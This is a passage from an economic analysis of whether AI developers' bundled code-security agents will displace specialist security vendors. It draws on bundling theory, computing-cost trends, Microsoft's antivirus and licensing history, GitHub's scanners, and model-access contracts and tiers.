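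Bakos and Brynjolfsson, in *Bundling Information Goods* (1999), credit George Stigler with the two-product insight and extend it to bundles of any size. If customers' valuations of each product are spread evenly from $0 to $100, a seller of a single product does best to charge $50 and sell to half the customers, which earns $25 per potential customer. One customer's valuations of many unrelated products tend to average about $50, so a seller of a very large bundle can charge almost $50 per product, sell to nearly everyone and almost double its revenue. A bundle of two raises revenue by only about 9%. An assistant sold with one scanner is a small bundle, although a general subscription that includes writing, research, coding and security tools would be larger. *Bundling and competition on the Internet*, their 2000 follow-up, calls these benefits "economies of aggregation" and finds that they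 don't depend on economies of scale or network effects, though they do require the cost of serving one more customer (the marginal cost) to be very low.

### When every scan costs money

If each customer who gets the scanner costs c to serve, selling separately earns 170 − c, because only the bank buys the scanner. The bundle earns 240 − 2c, because both companies get the scanner. The bundle therefore earns more only if c is below 70.

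The developer could also offer the assistant alone at 90 beside the bundle at 120. The start-up buys the assistant alone (a price slightly below 90 would ensure this) and the bank buys the bundle, so the developer earns 210 − c. This is more than it earns from the compulsory bundle when c exceeds 30, the value the start-up places on the scanner.

| Cost per scanner customer | Separate sale | Bundle only | Bundle, or assistant alone |
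|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 240 | 210 |
| 20 | 150 | 200 | 190 |
| 50 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
| 75 | 95 | 90 | 135 |

Bakos and Brynjolfsson reach the same conclusion more generally, that mixed bundling beats pure bundling when there are marginal costs. Their results suggest that a threshold of 70 is unusually high, since the example gives the two companies exactly opposite tastes. With independent valuations of up to $100, a pure bundle of two products becomes less profitable than separate sale at a cost of $14 per product. For a very large bundle, the threshold is $41, but it falls to 41 cents if 99% of customers have no use for any given product.

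An unused scanning agent costs its developer almost nothing. But a customer who pays a flat fee has reason to keep scanning as long as another scan has any value, so the start-up could easily run up 50 in computing costs for the developer while valuing the feature at only 30. Microsoft didn't have this problem when it competed with RealNetworks, because customers ran its software on their own computers and an extra hour of use cost Microsoft nothing.

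Anthropic, OpenAI and Google avoid the problem by charging for use, so the start-up runs only the scans it considers worth the price. But metering also weakens the bundle, because the customer can compare the price of each scan with a specialist's. In the insurer's case, every extra dollar of usage fee raises the specialist's maximum price by a dollar. A developer can either absorb the computing cost and earn less from the bundle, or pass the cost on and let specialists charge more. This makes AI bundling weaker than ordinary software bundling. It mainly benefits rule-based scanners, which have no model bill. A specialist whose product runs on a frontier model has to cover similar computing costs out of its 25.

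Developers could compromise by including a fixed allowance, but agents' costs are hard to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues had eight models each attempt 500 real software repairs four times. A model's most expensive attempt at a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, and some differed by a factor of 30. The models predicted their own token use poorly and consistently guessed too low. They also tended to use more tokens on problems none of them solved than on problems they all solved. A flat price puts this risk on the developer, while metering puts it on the customer, who pays even when the agent fails. Some customers may pay extra to a specialist that can promise a fixed annual price.

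### Cheaper models and longer tasks

If computing costs fall quickly enough, the difference between AI and ordinary software will shrink. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost of a given level of performance falls 66% a quarter when that level is new and 32% a quarter after two years.

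At that rate, a scanning cost of 50 per customer would fall to about 4 in a year. The developer in the two-company example would then do best to include the scanner for everyone. But the full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), uses five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which involves searching a large program for flaws. The decline in costs was also uneven. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast...* (2026) reports that costs on a difficult mathematics test barely moved for a long period before dropping sharply in mid-2026.

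List prices suggest a much slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price per token for a given level of capability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months of that period. The 95% interval is wide, from about 10% to 59% a year. A 40% fall would reduce the scanning cost from 50 to 30, the point at which the developer is indifferent between the compulsory bundle and the mixed one. If the agent also used twice as many tokens, the cost would instead rise to 60.

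The two estimates are compatible because they measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, including any savings from using fewer tokens. Zhu tracks the list price per token across all models on sale, not only the cheapest at each level of ability. Zhu can't establish that quality-adjusted prices for completed tasks fell at all, but that part of the study covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier and relies on token counts from a single date, so it can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

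Which estimate matters more depends on what the customer wants from a scan. Epoch AI's measure is the better guide for a customer who wants the same check every week, such as whether any page shows one person's records to another, because that customer can move to the cheapest model that does it reliably. Customers who fear attackers with the newest models may want to scan with the newest model too, and the price of doing that doesn't fall in the same way. Zhu finds that a new model usually launches at about the price of the models it surpasses, and that its price barely changes afterwards. *The Price of Progress* (2025) likewise found that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running frontier-level models had risen because they did more computation.

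In the study by Bai and colleagues, an agent doing a coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code, mostly because the agent fed the same files and earlier steps back into the model at every turn. This figure compares two kinds of work and isn't a yearly growth rate. If cost rose in proportion to tokens, a company that moved from chat to agents would get back to its old bill only after the price per token had fallen 13-fold a year for almost three years. The actual cost increase is probably smaller, because developers charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes.

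Developers have room to make scans cheaper by cutting wasted computation, even if token prices stay flat. Accuracy on a given problem typically peaked at a moderate level of spending, and the more expensive attempts involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. On the same problems, GPT-5 used on average over 1.5 million fewer tokens per task than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The supply of computing may also matter. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If demand grows faster than that, developers will have reason to keep charging even for scans that cost them little, because free scans would use capacity that other customers would pay for.

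Routine scans that a small model can handle are therefore the most likely to become a free feature, while deep searches with the newest models will probably be billed by usage for longer. The free scans may not come from Anthropic or OpenAI, since cheap models are available to everyone. A security vendor could include the same scans in its own subscription, using a small commercial or open-weight model.

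## When general platforms entered security before

Microsoft has entered the antivirus market four times since 1993, with products that differed in price, quality and distribution. Comparing the attempts helps separate the effect of a low price from the effect of being preinstalled. The attempts are evidence about absorption by replacement, although Microsoft owned an operating system rather than a frontier model.

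### Four attempts at antivirus

Antivirus programs of the early 1990s mostly compared files with a list of known viruses, so they needed regular updates to catch new ones. In March 1993, Microsoft released MS-DOS 6.0 with an antivirus program included at no extra charge. Microsoft Anti-Virus was a cut-down version of a product from a specialist, Central Point Software, and recognized 1,234 viruses. Users had to get new lists from an electronic bulletin board and install them by hand. Symantec, the maker of Norton AntiVirus, bought Central Point in 1994 and released the last update for Microsoft's program in 1996. The specialists kept the market, probably because customers needed the updates more than the program.

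Microsoft's second attempt, Windows Live OneCare, went on sale in May 2006. It combined antivirus, a firewall and backup for $49.95 a year on up to three computers. Customers had to choose it over Norton or McAfee, and it had no advantage in price or convenience to make up for its poor early test results. In February 2007 it came last of 17 products in a test by AV-Comparatives, an independent laboratory. It later improved, coming second in a May 2009 test of how well products caught new malicious software, but Microsoft had already announced that it would stop selling OneCare.

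The replacement, Microsoft Security Essentials, was free from its launch in September 2009, but Windows users still had to download it. In 2012, Microsoft built much the same software into Windows 8 under the name Windows Defender and turned it on by default, so users who did nothing now had protection. Defender switched itself off if the user installed another antivirus program.

Defender was not yet a strong product. AV-TEST, another laboratory, refused to certify Security Essentials in late 2012 because it missed too many new threats. Defender reached the top of such tests only later, earning full marks for protection in December 2017. In 2019 Microsoft said that more than half of Windows machines used Defender as their antivirus program. Microsoft had therefore installed Defender by default several years before it was a high-quality product, and succeeded about 25 years after its first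 attempt.

Free antivirus from AVG and Avast was already popular before 2009, so Microsoft was only partly responsible for pushing the price of basic protection towards zero. The consumer business also survived. Symantec sold its corporate security division to Broadcom in 2019, and its consumer division later merged with Avast. The combined company, Gen Digital, sells subscriptions that add identity-theft monitoring and private browsing to antivirus. Gartner forecasts that households will still spend $9.0 billion on security software in 2026. Defender came to account for most use of basic antivirus, but specialists that sold additional features kept a good deal of the revenue.

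### Access to the Windows kernel

Microsoft also decided how well its rivals' products could work on Windows. A security product that runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system with full control of the machine, can stop a malicious program before it starts and is harder for an intruder to switch off. Antivirus vendors used to get this access by modifying the Windows kernel themselves, which could make it unstable.

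From 2005, 64-bit versions of Windows blocked such modifications. Symantec and McAfee objected publicly in 2006, when Microsoft was about to bring the same protection to many more users with Windows Vista and had just begun selling a competing security product, OneCare. They argued that Microsoft was disabling some of their best defences, and Microsoft replied that malicious software used the same techniques. Both claims were true. After pressure from the European Commission, Microsoft agreed to build approved interfaces that restored some of the capabilities vendors had lost. In 2009 it went further and promised the Commission that other companies' security products could use the same Windows interfaces as its own.

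The dispute returned in 2024, after a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers. A Microsoft spokesman said that the 2009 commitment prevented the company from closing off its system as Apple had. But the commitment required equal treatment, so Microsoft could have moved other companies' security products out of the kernel as long as it moved Defender too. In 2025, Microsoft and security vendors began testing a version of Windows that lets the vendors' products run outside the kernel.

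Endpoint vendors survived Microsoft's entry partly because a regulator protected their access to Windows interfaces. Without the 2009 commitment, Microsoft could have reserved the best interfaces for Defender, and rivals that couldn't use them might have failed even with better detection methods.

### Security inside the business licence

Large organizations usually license Windows, email and office software per employee, and Microsoft includes its most advanced security tools only in the expensive tiers. The US government's versions are the G3 and the G5, and the G5's retail price is nearly 60% higher. According to an investigation by the newsroom ProPublica, Microsoft had tried for years to move federal customers to the G5 with little success, because many already had other vendors' products for some of the same jobs.

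In 2021, after a series of foreign intrusions into government systems, the White House asked technology companies for help. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and let agencies use the G5's security features free for up to a year. It also sent consultants to install them, which mattered because an earlier free trial of a tool for investigating attacks had attracted fewer agencies than Microsoft hoped. Former salespeople told ProPublica that customers often don't use a free product if they have to install it and retrain staff.

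The same salespeople said that every Defense Department customer that took the offer, including all the military services, began paying for the G5 when its agreement was up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies did too. Microsoft's staff advised agencies to drop competing products as redundant, and one former salesperson said that an upgrade could typically displace half a dozen or more vendors. Executives at Trellix and Proofpoint said their companies lost federal business.

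A free year can change a customer's choice even if the products stay the same. Suppose the insurer pays $100 a year per employee for a basic licence and $72 for six separate security products, a total of $172. Microsoft's higher licence costs $160 and replaces all six, but the insurer thinks its present products are worth $15 more than Microsoft's. Subtracting that $15 brings the cost of its present arrangement to $157, so it turns down the upgrade at $160.

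If Microsoft then offers the upgrade free for a year, the insurer accepts, cancels the six contracts and saves $72. At renewal, going back would cost $157 again, plus perhaps $10 to reinstall the old products and retrain staff. Since that $167 total is more than the upgrade's $160 price, the insurer keeps the upgrade, even though it had rejected it at the same price before.

Microsoft disputes this account. It told ProPublica that agencies had no obligation to buy, and that they kept the upgrades because the software performed well. The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products and called the upgrade crucial to its security goals. Both accounts could be true of different agencies. ProPublica interviewed eight former Microsoft employees who worked on the offer. Most spoke anonymously, and the most prominent of those named now works for Trellix, a Microsoft competitor.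 ProPublica's claim that agencies later paid is well supported, but the report gives no total for what they spent or what the displaced vendors lost, so those amounts can't be compared with Microsoft's or its rivals' revenue.

Microsoft has since used the G5 to sell other products. In September 2025, it reached a pricing agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for US agencies. The GSA (2025) announced that the agreement included discounts on Sentinel, Microsoft's log analysis product, and that some of the agreement's prices would last up to 36 months. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft to Offer US Over $6b in Savings on Cloud Services* (2025) reported that the agreement also gave millions of existing G5 users Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, free for up to 12 months.

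ProPublica's lesson for governments buying AI is "Be wary of freebies." Anthropic's free credits for Claude Security resemble the G5 offer in that a customer might cancel its existing scanner while the credits last. But the credits last only two months, and a code scanner needs much less installation than a suite covering every employee, so returning to the old product should be easier.

### What competition authorities have done

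The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been examining Microsoft's bundling since at least November 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that part of the inquiry concerned Entra ID, which checks users' identities when they log in. Fortune (2025) reported that the inquiry continued under the Trump administration, with questions about software licensing and AI. At least half a dozen companies later received formal demands for information, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI*. The FTC was still gathering evidence in June, according to Network World's *FTC broadens Microsoft probe to cloud, AI, and software bundling* (2026), and it may not bring a case.

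Britain went further on 16 October 2026, when the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the regulator impose rules specific to the company. The investigation covers Defender and Entra as well as Windows and Office, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. The status is not a finding of wrongdoing, and any rules would need a separate process (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). The CMA has until 13 February 2027 to make a final decision on the designation (CMA, 2026, *Proposed decision*).

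The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) provisionally believes that Microsoft is strong largely because customers face obstacles when they switch. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, lists commercial practices and integration advantages among these obstacles. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, a lobby group, wants the CMA to act quickly against tying and barriers to connecting rival products.

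Microsoft (2026) argued in its June submission that suites save effort for small companies and public bodies, and that customers who prefer separate products can still use them. It named CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Palo Alto Networks and Wiz as competitors, and said that many people use Okta, a rival identity product, to log in to Microsoft's own software. The success of these companies shows that the bundle leaves room for some specialists, but it is weaker evidence of how much, because companies that lost their customers to the bundle don't appear on such a list. Okta's customers are also unrepresentative, since they have all chosen not to rely entirely on Microsoft for identity.

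### CrowdStrike beside the bundle

CrowdStrike is the best evidence for Microsoft's side of this argument. Its reported annual recurring revenue grew more than thirteenfold, from $313 million in January 2019 to $4.24 billion in January 2025. During those years, Defender became a strong product and Microsoft pushed the G5 and its private-sector equivalent.

Microsoft's security business grew quickly at the same time. Its sales passed $10 billion in 2020 and $20 billion in 2022, although these figures include identity and device management as well as endpoint protection. Both companies could grow because the market was expanding and older vendors were losing customers, who might move to either one. Two of those vendors, Symantec and McAfee, had sold their corporate security businesses by the end of 2021.

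CrowdStrike, founded in 2011, designed its software to send telemetry from every device to a central service and look for suspicious behaviour, while much of the older software still relied heavily on lists of known malicious files. Microsoft released a comparable service for businesses in 2016, but reserved it for expensive licences and didn't offer a Mac version until 2019. CrowdStrike therefore had a clear advantage for several years, and then competed with a Microsoft bundle that cost extra.

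Some customers also had reason to want a second company monitoring Microsoft's software. ProPublica reported that attackers exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product during the SolarWinds intrusions, discovered in 2020, and that Chinese hackers used other Microsoft lapses to read senior US officials' email in 2023. A federal review board severely criticized Microsoft over the second attack. An independent endpoint vendor can't prevent every such failure, but its own product is less likely to fail for the same reason.

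CrowdStrike's growth is good evidence that a specialist can prosper against security tools bundled with a platform, but not that most specialists will. CrowdStrike had a technical lead, a large pool of telemetry and protected access to Windows. A code scanner has no comparable pool of customer data, and its lead over AI agents is already small.

### Cloud providers' own tools and Wiz

Amazon, Microsoft and Google could see how customers had configured their cloud accounts, and all three were selling security tools for those accounts by 2019. Basic checks were often free or cheap, and customers could turn them on without installing anything. The bundling argument implies that this should have left little of the market for a newcomer.

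Wiz, founded in 2020, nevertheless reached ARR of about $500 million in 2024, partly because it worked across cloud providers. A company that rents servers from both Amazon and Microsoft would otherwise have two sets of alerts in two formats. Wiz could connect to both accounts without installing a program on every server. It also combined findings that might each look minor in a list of thousands but together showed how an attacker could get in. For instance, a customer could see that a server was open to the internet, ran a program with a known flaw and held a password to the claims database.

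Coverage of multiple clouds can't fully explain Wiz's success, because Wiz kept growing after Microsoft extended its own tool to Amazon's cloud in 2021. This suggests that customers also valued how Wiz ranked problems or preferred a supplier that didn't sell cloud services. The cloud providers' tools failed to replace Wiz, but its independence ended when Google bought it.

The need to cover several vendors' products would protect specialized code scanners less than it protected cloud security companies. Amazon's early tools couldn't inspect a Microsoft account, but Claude Security can read code that OpenAI's Codex wrote, and Codex can read code that Claude wrote. An insurer whose programmers use both assistants doesn't need a neutral company just to cover all its code. It might still want one to rank the findings from both agents and keep a single record for auditors.

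### GitHub's built-in code scanner

GitHub is a closer comparison to Anthropic and OpenAI than Windows is. Programmers use it to store code and review one another's changes, so it reaches the people whose code a scanner checks when flaws are easiest to fix. Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018. GitHub then bought Semmle, which made the CodeQL static analyser, in 2019 and released code scanning based on CodeQL in September 2020.

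GitHub's code scanner was free for public code. For private code, a company had to buy GitHub's security package, at a list price of $49 a month for each programmer who contributed. An insurer with 200 programmers would have paid $117,600 a year. In 2025 GitHub began selling the code-scanning part separately for $30, which would cut the insurer's bill to $72,000. The insurer would still have to decide whether the scanner was worth the money, much as it would with Snyk or Checkmarx. GitHub also displays results from other companies' scanners on the same page as its own.

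Specialists did fairly well in these conditions. Snyk reported passing $300 million in ARR by the end of 2024, more than four years after GitHub launched its scanner. Microsoft doesn't publish the scanner's revenue, so its market share is unclear, and specialists might have grown faster without it. But customers did not come to expect free code scanning with their code storage.

Composition analysis, which checks the outside libraries a program uses, comes closer to testing what happens when a platform gives a security tool away. In 2019 GitHub bought Dependabot, which warns programmers about vulnerable libraries and proposes newer versions, and made it free, even for private code. Investors still agreed in 2024 to pay up to $2.1 billion for Black Duck, a vendor best known for composition analysis. Larger customers pay for things Dependabot does less well or not at all, such as checking the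 legal terms attached to each library and covering code stored outside GitHub.

Neither of GitHub's tools seemed likely to work much better than the specialists' products. CodeQL, like other static analysers, would probably not have caught the missing ownership check on the insurer's claims page. An AI agent that catches such mistakes gives customers a stronger reason to switch than GitHub did. GitHub's experience is therefore better evidence about the effects of convenience and price than about what happens when the platform's tool also works better.

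### What displacement required

In a case outside security, RealNetworks lost the streaming-media market to a free player that Microsoft built into Windows. The legal remedies came late and did not restore RealNetworks' position. In 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to offer a version of Windows without the player, but Microsoft charged the same price for that version and hardly anyone bought it. In 2005 Microsoft settled with RealNetworks for $761 million in cash and services.

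| What the platform added | Extra price | Quality | What happened to specialists | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus in MS-DOS, 1993 | None | Poor without updates | Kept the market | Last update after 3 years |
| OneCare, 2006 | $49.95 a year | Poor, then better | Kept the market | Sales ended after 3 years |
| Security Essentials and Defender, 2009 | None | Weak in 2012, strong by 2017 | Lost much of their use, kept part of the revenue | About 10 years |
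| G5 security tools, 2021 | None for up to a year, then nearly 60% on the licence | Disputed | Some lost federal contracts | 1 to 2 years |
| Cloud providers' tools, by 2019 | Free or metered | Good mainly on the provider's own cloud | Wiz grew large, then Google bought it | 5 to 6 years |
| GitHub code scanning, 2020 | None for public code; $49 a month per programmer for private code | Comparable with other static analysers | Kept growing | More than 4 years |
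| Media player in Windows, late 1990s | None | No major advantage | RealNetworks lost its lead | A few years |

In the three clearest cases of displacement, the product was at least adequate, it cost nothing extra at first, and someone other than the customer installed it. A zero price was not enough by itself, since the MS-DOS tool was free and failed. Superior quality wasn't necessary, since Defender and the media player spread without it. OneCare failed on price and convenience. GitHub's scanner was convenient but charged for private code, which is the code most companies would pay to have checked.

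Seven well-known cases can only suggest a pattern. Famous displacements are easier to remember than failed entries, which makes platforms look more dangerous than they are. Intel paid $7.7 billion for McAfee in 2011 to build security into its chips. It had not displaced other antivirus vendors by 2016, when it agreed to sell a majority stake at a valuation of $4.2 billion. In 2019 Chronicle, a company owned by Google's parent, launched a log analysis service that charged by customer size instead of data volume. Shares of Splunk, the specialist that seemed most exposed, fell on the news, but the company kept growing and Cisco bought it for $28 billion in 2024.

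In most of the envelopment attempts that Eisenmann and colleagues reviewed, the older firm also stayed in business for at least some years. The fall in security shares after Anthropic's February 2026 announcement is weak evidence of displacement, because Splunk's investors had a similar reaction to a product that did the company little lasting harm.

### How AI developers differ from Microsoft

Changing operating systems is slow and expensive. An insurer that left Windows would have to replace thousands of laptops or install a new operating system on them, retrain claims handlers, and find substitutes for programs that run only on Windows. Microsoft could therefore offer a mediocre antivirus program for years without losing many Windows customers, and use the time to improve it.

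Changing models is much easier. Many companies already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, and GitHub's coding assistant offers models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Microsoft told the CMA that it was adding support for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets any developer's agent connect to the same data and tools. If Anthropic's bundled scanner were mediocre, the insurer could move to another assistant without replacing its laptops.

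A security agent is harder to replace than a bare model. After a year of use, it may hold an edited threat model, records of which findings the insurer chose to ignore, and permission to change code automatically, all of which the insurer would have to move to a new product. But AI can also reduce the cost of moving, because a coding agent can write much of the connecting software. In the licence example, the free year worked because returning to the old products cost an extra $10. If agents cut that to $2, the old products would cost $157 + $2 = $159, against $160 for the bundle, and the insurer would return to the specialists.

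The company that controls a programmer's tools may not be the one that trains the model. GitHub and the makers of code editors decide which scanner appears by default and which model runs behind it. That makes their position more like Microsoft's with Windows than Anthropic's is when its model is one of several options. If one of them included a free AI scanner and ran it on the cheapest adequate model, specialists would lose revenue, but a frontier developer might gain little. Anthropic and OpenAI choose both the default scanner and the model in Claude Code and Codex, so they have a stronger position with customers who work directly in those tools.

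Two differences favour the AI developers. Microsoft needed many years to make its antivirus program competitive, while the best coding agents matched a good conventional scanner within a year of the first commercial launch. AI developers therefore don't have the weakness that made the MS-DOS tool fail and damaged OneCare. They have also made no commitment like the one Microsoft gave the European Commission in 2009, which guaranteed its rivals the same interfaces as its own products. A specialist that builds its scanner on Claude has no assurance that Anthropic will give it the model Claude Security uses, or will do so as soon as Claude Security gets it.

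## When the model supplier is also a competitor

A specialist whose code scanner runs on Claude or GPT buys its most important component from a company that sells its own scanner. The risk depends mostly on what the contract allows and how easily the specialist could buy a similar model elsewhere. The same question applies to endpoint, cloud and log-analysis vendors, which are building the same models into their products.

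### Daybreak's two tiers

By default, OpenAI's models refuse many requests that could help an attacker. This is a nuisance for an insurer's security team that wants a working exploit to prove a flaw is real. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers of access for vetted users (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as analysing malicious software or checking a patch. It removes an outer filter that screens requests to OpenAI's general-purpose models. The models' training also leads them to refuse some requests, so OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less often. That model is available under Daybreak Red, the tier for tasks such as developing exploits and staging authorized attacks. In OpenAI's own test on advanced requests of this kind, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The general model it was built on,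 GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with normal access and 2.0% with Blue. But GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports.

A code-scanning company can therefore do a lot with a general model, while a firm that tests clients' networks by attacking them has good reason to want Red. By late November, OpenAI offered reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol under Blue. It required Red for the newer GPT-6.2 models and a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. A commercial agreement doesn't guarantee access to any of them.

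Both tiers normally cover only an organization's own defence. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* rules out "externally offered security services", so a monitoring firm with ordinary Blue access can use the models to protect its own laptops but not the insurer's. The firm has to join OpenAI's partner programme to use them for clients.

### Selling through security vendors

OpenAI launched the partner programme on 22 June, in the same announcement as an update to its own scanner, Codex Security. The announcement displayed the logos of 28 firms, including CrowdStrike, Cisco, Okta and the consultancies Accenture and PwC. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced more than 35 partner products and services. By then, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces for Daybreak.

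OpenAI lists what several partners have built with its models. CrowdStrike uses the models to assess risks in customers' cloud accounts and suggest repairs. Sophos uses them to check whether an attacker could exploit a weakness, and shows the evidence for each conclusion. Elastic uses them to sort alerts, so its customers don't have to set up a model themselves. Cisco was still validating its integration in early December, so the number of announcements is a poor measure of how many customers use these products.

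Anthropic also sells through vendors. When Anthropic opened Claude Security to all Enterprise customers in April, it named six vendors that were embedding the same model, Opus 4.7, in their own tools: CrowdStrike, Microsoft Security, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, TrendAI and Wiz. Five consultancies, including Deloitte and Infosys, were helping companies install products built on Claude. An insurer could therefore pay Anthropic directly for Opus 4.7's analysis, or get it through a vendor or a consultant.

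Anthropic has a different relationship with a larger group of vendors. Kovacs, in *Anthropic Expands Claude’s Enterprise Security Governance With 28 New Integrations*, reports that 28 security and compliance platforms can now read conversations and activity logs from companies' Claude accounts. The integrations let these platforms monitor Claude but don't supply them with a model. Anthropic still has a reason to stay on good terms with the vendors, since a large company may hesitate to adopt an assistant that its security tools can't monitor.

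### Who controls the customer, the data and the price

Under OpenAI's partner programme, the vendor keeps its relationship with the customer. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) states that access to the underlying models remains with the partner and does not pass directly to the partner's customer. If the insurer buys CrowdStrike's cloud product, it sees the model's assessment on CrowdStrike's dashboard but doesn't get an account to query the model directly or use it for other work.

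This rule has an obvious safety purpose, because OpenAI can vet a few dozen partners more thoroughly than all their customers. It also helps the partners commercially, because customers can't easily tell the model's contribution from the partner's. But it restricts only the partners and their customers, so OpenAI can still sell Codex Security to the same insurer, and the insurer can still apply for Daybreak Blue on its own.

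Control over data and prices depends on contracts, and those that OpenAI and Anthropic sign with security partners do not appear to be public. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, have no section on Daybreak or its partners. But the companies' standard business terms show where a negotiation would start. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement.

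| | Anthropic, standard terms | OpenAI, standard terms of May 2025 | Security partners' contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the vendor's data to train models | Not allowed | Only if the vendor explicitly agrees | Unknown |
| Building rival products | Not allowed without Anthropic's approval | Vendor may not use output to develop rival AI models, with some exceptions | Unknown |
| Ending the contract | Anthropic may end it for any reason with 30 days' notice | Only for insolvency, closure or an unrepaired breach; otherwise the agreed term runs out | Unknown |
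| Raising list prices | 30 days after posting, or sooner if Anthropic notifies the vendor | 14 days after posting | Unknown |
| Getting new models as soon as the developer's own product | No promise | No promise | Unknown |
| Compensation for lost profits | Generally excluded | Generally excluded | Unknown |

A newer version of OpenAI's agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms. The summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* indicates that OpenAI can still suspend a customer if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the rules, or if suspension is necessary to prevent harm.

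Vendors' data is fairly well protected. Anthropic's terms also treat everything a vendor sends to Claude as confidential, so Anthropic isn't allowed to study a rival's prompts to improve Claude Security. Feedback and billing records are less well protected. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms let them use customers' feedback freely, and OpenAI invites partners to develop new workflows alongside its engineers. If a vendor's engineer explained how to stop the model from raising a common false alarm, that advice might count as feedback. A developer could also see from its billing records which security products were growing fastest, and neither company's terms clearly stop it from acting on that knowledge.

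Anthropic's ban on rival products is potentially more serious. Its literal wording covers a code scanner built with Claude, because Anthropic now sells a code scanner. The same terms allow customers to power their own products with Claude, and Anthropic promotes vendors that do so, which suggests that it doesn't apply the ban to all of them. Still, a small scanner company without written approval depends on Anthropic not enforcing the ban. OpenAI's ban was narrower and would mainly affect a vendor that wanted to train its own models, as Palo Alto Networks might after its purchase of Applied Compute.

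Thirty days is also very little time to replace the model inside a finished security product. The vendor would have to rewrite its instructions for the new model, test it on old cases and explain any changed results to customers. Anthropic can suspend service even sooner in some circumstances, including when serving the customer would materially raise its costs. Governments can interrupt supply too, as the US did in June with export controls on two Anthropic models. A large vendor has probably negotiated better contract terms, but a start-up that signed up online probably hasn't.

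The vendor sets the price the insurer pays, but the developer controls what the vendor is charged for the model. If the vendor has promised the insurer a fixed price for three years and its model bill rises after the first year, the vendor has to absorb the difference.

### When cutting off a vendor would pay

The most drastic form of foreclosure would be for a developer to stop supplying a rival vendor altogether. Suppose a developer earns a profit of 10 a year for each customer of a vendor that uses its model, and 40 for each customer who buys the developer's own product. If the vendor has 100 customers, cutting it off costs the developer 1,000. Each customer who then switches to the developer brings in 40, so the developer needs 25 of them to break even. In general:

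*break-even share = profit from supplying the vendor ÷ profit from selling directly*

Cutting off the vendor is therefore profitable only if more than a quarter of its customers switch to the developer. A second capable supplier doesn't change this threshold, but fewer customers would switch because the vendor can keep its product working. The numbers of switching customers below are invented to illustrate this.

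| What the vendor can use instead | Customers who switch to the developer | Profit gained | Profit lost | Net result for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing adequate | 60 | 2,400 | 1,000 | +1,400 |
| A somewhat weaker model | 25 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| An equally good model | 5 | 200 | 1,000 | −800 |

Other vendors would also notice. If a second vendor of the same size became worried and moved all its business to another supplier, the developer would lose 2,000 instead of 1,000, and would break even only if half of the first vendor's customers switched. If three other vendors left, all of those customers would have to switch.

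The figure of 40 may also be too high for today's products. Claude Security has no platform fee, so Anthropic sells tokens whether a scan runs in its own product or in a vendor's. If a direct customer brought in 12 instead of 40, the break-even share would rise to 83%. A direct customer might be worth more than 12 if it also bought other Claude products or became less likely to leave. But as long as developers charge only for use, they have little reason to cut off a vendor that buys a lot of tokens. They have even less reason in endpoint protection, where Anthropic and OpenAI sell no product for the vendor's customers to switch to.

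OpenAI's choice of partners fits this reasoning, but it is weak evidence of foreclosure. The 28 firms it displayed in June include many endpoint, network and identity vendors but not Snyk, Checkmarx or Veracode, which compete most directly with Codex Security. However, these three may not have applied, and scanner companies can use OpenAI's general models without joining the programme. The list also includes Wiz and Tenable, whose work overlaps somewhat with OpenAI's.

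A developer has more incentive to delay a vendor's access to a new model than to refuse it. Suppose the developer gives the model to its own scanner three months before the vendor gets it, and 5 of the vendor's 100 customers switch to that scanner. The developer loses 50 in profit from the vendor and gains 200 from the scanner. As long as the vendor keeps buying, each customer who switches raises the developer's profit by 30, so delay is profitable however few switch. Claude Security now runs on a Mythos model, and Anthropic doesn't promise the same upgrade in its standard terms to vendors that embedded Opus 4.7.

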